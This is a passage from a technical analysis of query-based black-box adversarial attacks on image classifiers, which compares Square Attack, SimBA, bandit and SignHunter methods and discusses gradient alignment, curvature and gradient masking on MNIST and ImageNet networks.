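Square Attack had the lowest failure rate in every column. SimBA lost most of the advantage that Guo and colleagues had reported. When each failure was counted as 10,000 queries, SimBA used more queries than the bandit attack on Inception-v3 (about 3,970 vs. 2,320) and ResNet-50 (1,780 vs. 1,560). It used fewer only on VGG-16 (1,210 vs. 1,480).

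The perturbation limit explains much of this. SimBA's accepted steps are orthogonal, so after T steps the perturbation has a length of 0.2√T. It reaches the limit of 5 after 625 steps, or roughly 900 queries at the 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update that Guo and colleagues report. SimBA's low average on Inception-v3 is misleading because it excludes pictures that needed a larger perturbation, which counted as failures. On the pictures where all three attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

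Square Attack's lead was smaller in the 2026 experiments on the gradient-confusion defence. Under ℓ2, its success rate against the undefended CIFAR10 network was about five percentage points higher than the bandit attack's.

### What Square Attack exploits

On VGG-16 under ℓ∞, Square Attack's median number of queries was 1. Its random starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images, before the attack had any information about the gradient.

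A linear loss can hardly explain this. If the scores changed linearly, reversing every stripe would reverse the effect, so random stripes would help the attacker on only about half of the pictures, and nearly all of those would have to change label immediately. More plausibly, a stripe pattern and its reverse both help the attacker, which is an effect of curvature that alignment does not measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, are particularly sensitive to such stripes. SignHunter's quick successes with stripes may partly have the same cause.

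They also tested different shapes on ResNet-50 while keeping the rule for accepting changes the same. When each colour channel had one sign for the whole changed area, attacks using squares needed 73 queries on average, while attacks using the same number of scattered pixels needed 339. This fits the alignment explanation, since neighbouring pixels often have similar gradient values, so a single sign can match the gradient across much of a square.

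But squares also needed fewer queries when every value had its own random sign, 153 against 401. Under a linear loss, the typical effect of such a change depends on the sizes of the gradient components it covers, not on whether the pixels touch. Random squares cover the centre of a picture more often than its edges, and gradients may be larger at the centre, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

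Andriushchenko and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the network's filters. A filter's output can change most when all the pixels it covers change, and a square has room for more filter positions entirely inside it than any other shape of the same area. A 3×3 filter fits in 25 positions inside a 7×7 square, but it doesn't fit inside a single row of 49 pixels.

### When the exact gradient fails

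The clearest evidence against relying on alignment comes from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations instead. PGD used exact gradients, which have an alignment of 1, and the other attacks had 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the network's accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

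| Attack | Limit 2.0 | Limit 2.5 | Limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandit | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

This is an example of gradient masking, where the gradient at an image is a poor guide to nearby images that the model misclassifies. At the two larger limits, the bandit attack did much better than a single run of PGD, even though no estimate can be better aligned than the exact gradient. This may be because its probes measure the loss over a finite distance, so they can detect changes that the gradient at a single point misses. Random errors in its gradient estimates may also move it away from points where PGD gets stuck.

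SimBA, which does not estimate gradients, did worse than a single run of PGD at every limit, so avoiding gradient estimates was not enough by itself. SignHunter failed almost completely because its equal-sized changes reach only a few extreme points of the ℓ2 region.

Random starts made a similar difference on another MNIST network, trained with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the scores of different pictures. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, one run of PGD left accuracy at 62.4%, and 10,000 random starts reduced it to 4.1%. Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries. Following exact gradients could lead to errors on this network, but usually not from the first starting point.

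Random search had no such advantage when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the kind of attack it had been trained against. Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best earlier attack with full access to the network. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the figures were 92.58% and 93.33%. Square Attack had 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million per picture, so these figures measure robustness more than query efficiency.

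### Do accepted changes follow the gradient?

A defender of Definition 1 can reply that SimBA and Square Attack follow the gradient without computing an explicit estimate of it. If an attack proposes a change δ and the loss is linear over that distance, the loss rises by ⟨g*, δ⟩. The attack keeps the change only if this is positive, so every accepted change has a positive inner product with the true gradient. One can then treat the total change to the image as an estimate of the gradient's direction and measure its alignment like that of any other estimate.

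For SimBA, this score is easy to calculate. Suppose the loss is linear and the directions have random orientations. SimBA moves the same distance along each direction and learns only the sign of the slope, so after T directions the expected alignment of its total movement is about

0.80√(T/d)

This is the same as for an estimate from T signs. About half of the directions need a second query, so SimBA averages 1.5 queries per direction, close to what Guo and colleagues observed. For the same number of queries, its squared alignment is about 85% of that from two-sided differences and 42% of that from one-sided differences. SimBA is therefore a somewhat inefficient gradient estimator in a linear region with no pattern to exploit. Its good results must come from other advantages, such as a suitable step size or low-frequency directions.

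Researchers disagree about which attacks count as gradient estimation. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which uses SimBA-style changes to protect private pictures, notes that SimBA resembles finite differences but treats it as a method that does not estimate gradients directly. Suya and colleagues classify SimBA as gradient-free and SignHunter as gradient-based, although both attacks keep or undo each change after comparing two values.

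The defender's reply depends on the loss being nearly linear, which smoothness alone does not guarantee. If the loss has smoothness β, an accepted change of length m may have an alignment as low as −βm/(2‖g*‖₂). With β = 10, a gradient of length 5 and SimBA's step of 0.2, this limit is −0.2, whereas a random direction on a 299×299 picture typically has an alignment of 0.0019 in magnitude. Curvature could therefore determine which changes SimBA accepts.

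Guo and colleagues found that the correct label's probability fell almost linearly with step size on average, which supports the linear account. If the probability were exactly linear, one of the two signs of a step would always lower it unless the slope was zero. One of the signs did lower it for 98% of the cosine patterns they sampled, but for only 73% of single pixel values. The linear account therefore fits SimBA better with cosine patterns than with pixels.

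Square Attack makes much larger changes. With ε = 0.05, its first squares can move a 299×299 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to about 12, so there is less reason to expect the loss to be linear over that distance.

The convergence theorem of Andriushchenko and colleagues relies on a form of alignment. It requires the average absolute inner product between the proposed changes and every possible gradient to be at least a certain size. Squares with independent random signs meet this condition, but squares with one sign per channel do not, because their inner product with a gradient whose values cancel within each square is zero. Yet the single-sign version needed fewer than half as many queries in the experiments (73 vs. 153). A guarantee for every possible gradient is evidently less useful here than a good match to the patterns that networks respond to.

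In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small artificial linear classifiers to pass evidence for many labels through fewer internal values. They then derived the perturbation that most increases one label's score relative to another's. With 90 labels and 30 internal values, the cosine between this optimum and the perturbation each attack found was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack.

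These cosines compare finished perturbations with an optimum for one pair of labels, so they do not measure alignment with the loss gradient during an attack. They suggest, however, that Square Attack can reach a wrong label by a much less direct route than PGD. Stevinson and colleagues did not compare the attacks' query counts, so the experiment does not show whether the more direct attacks also needed fewer queries.
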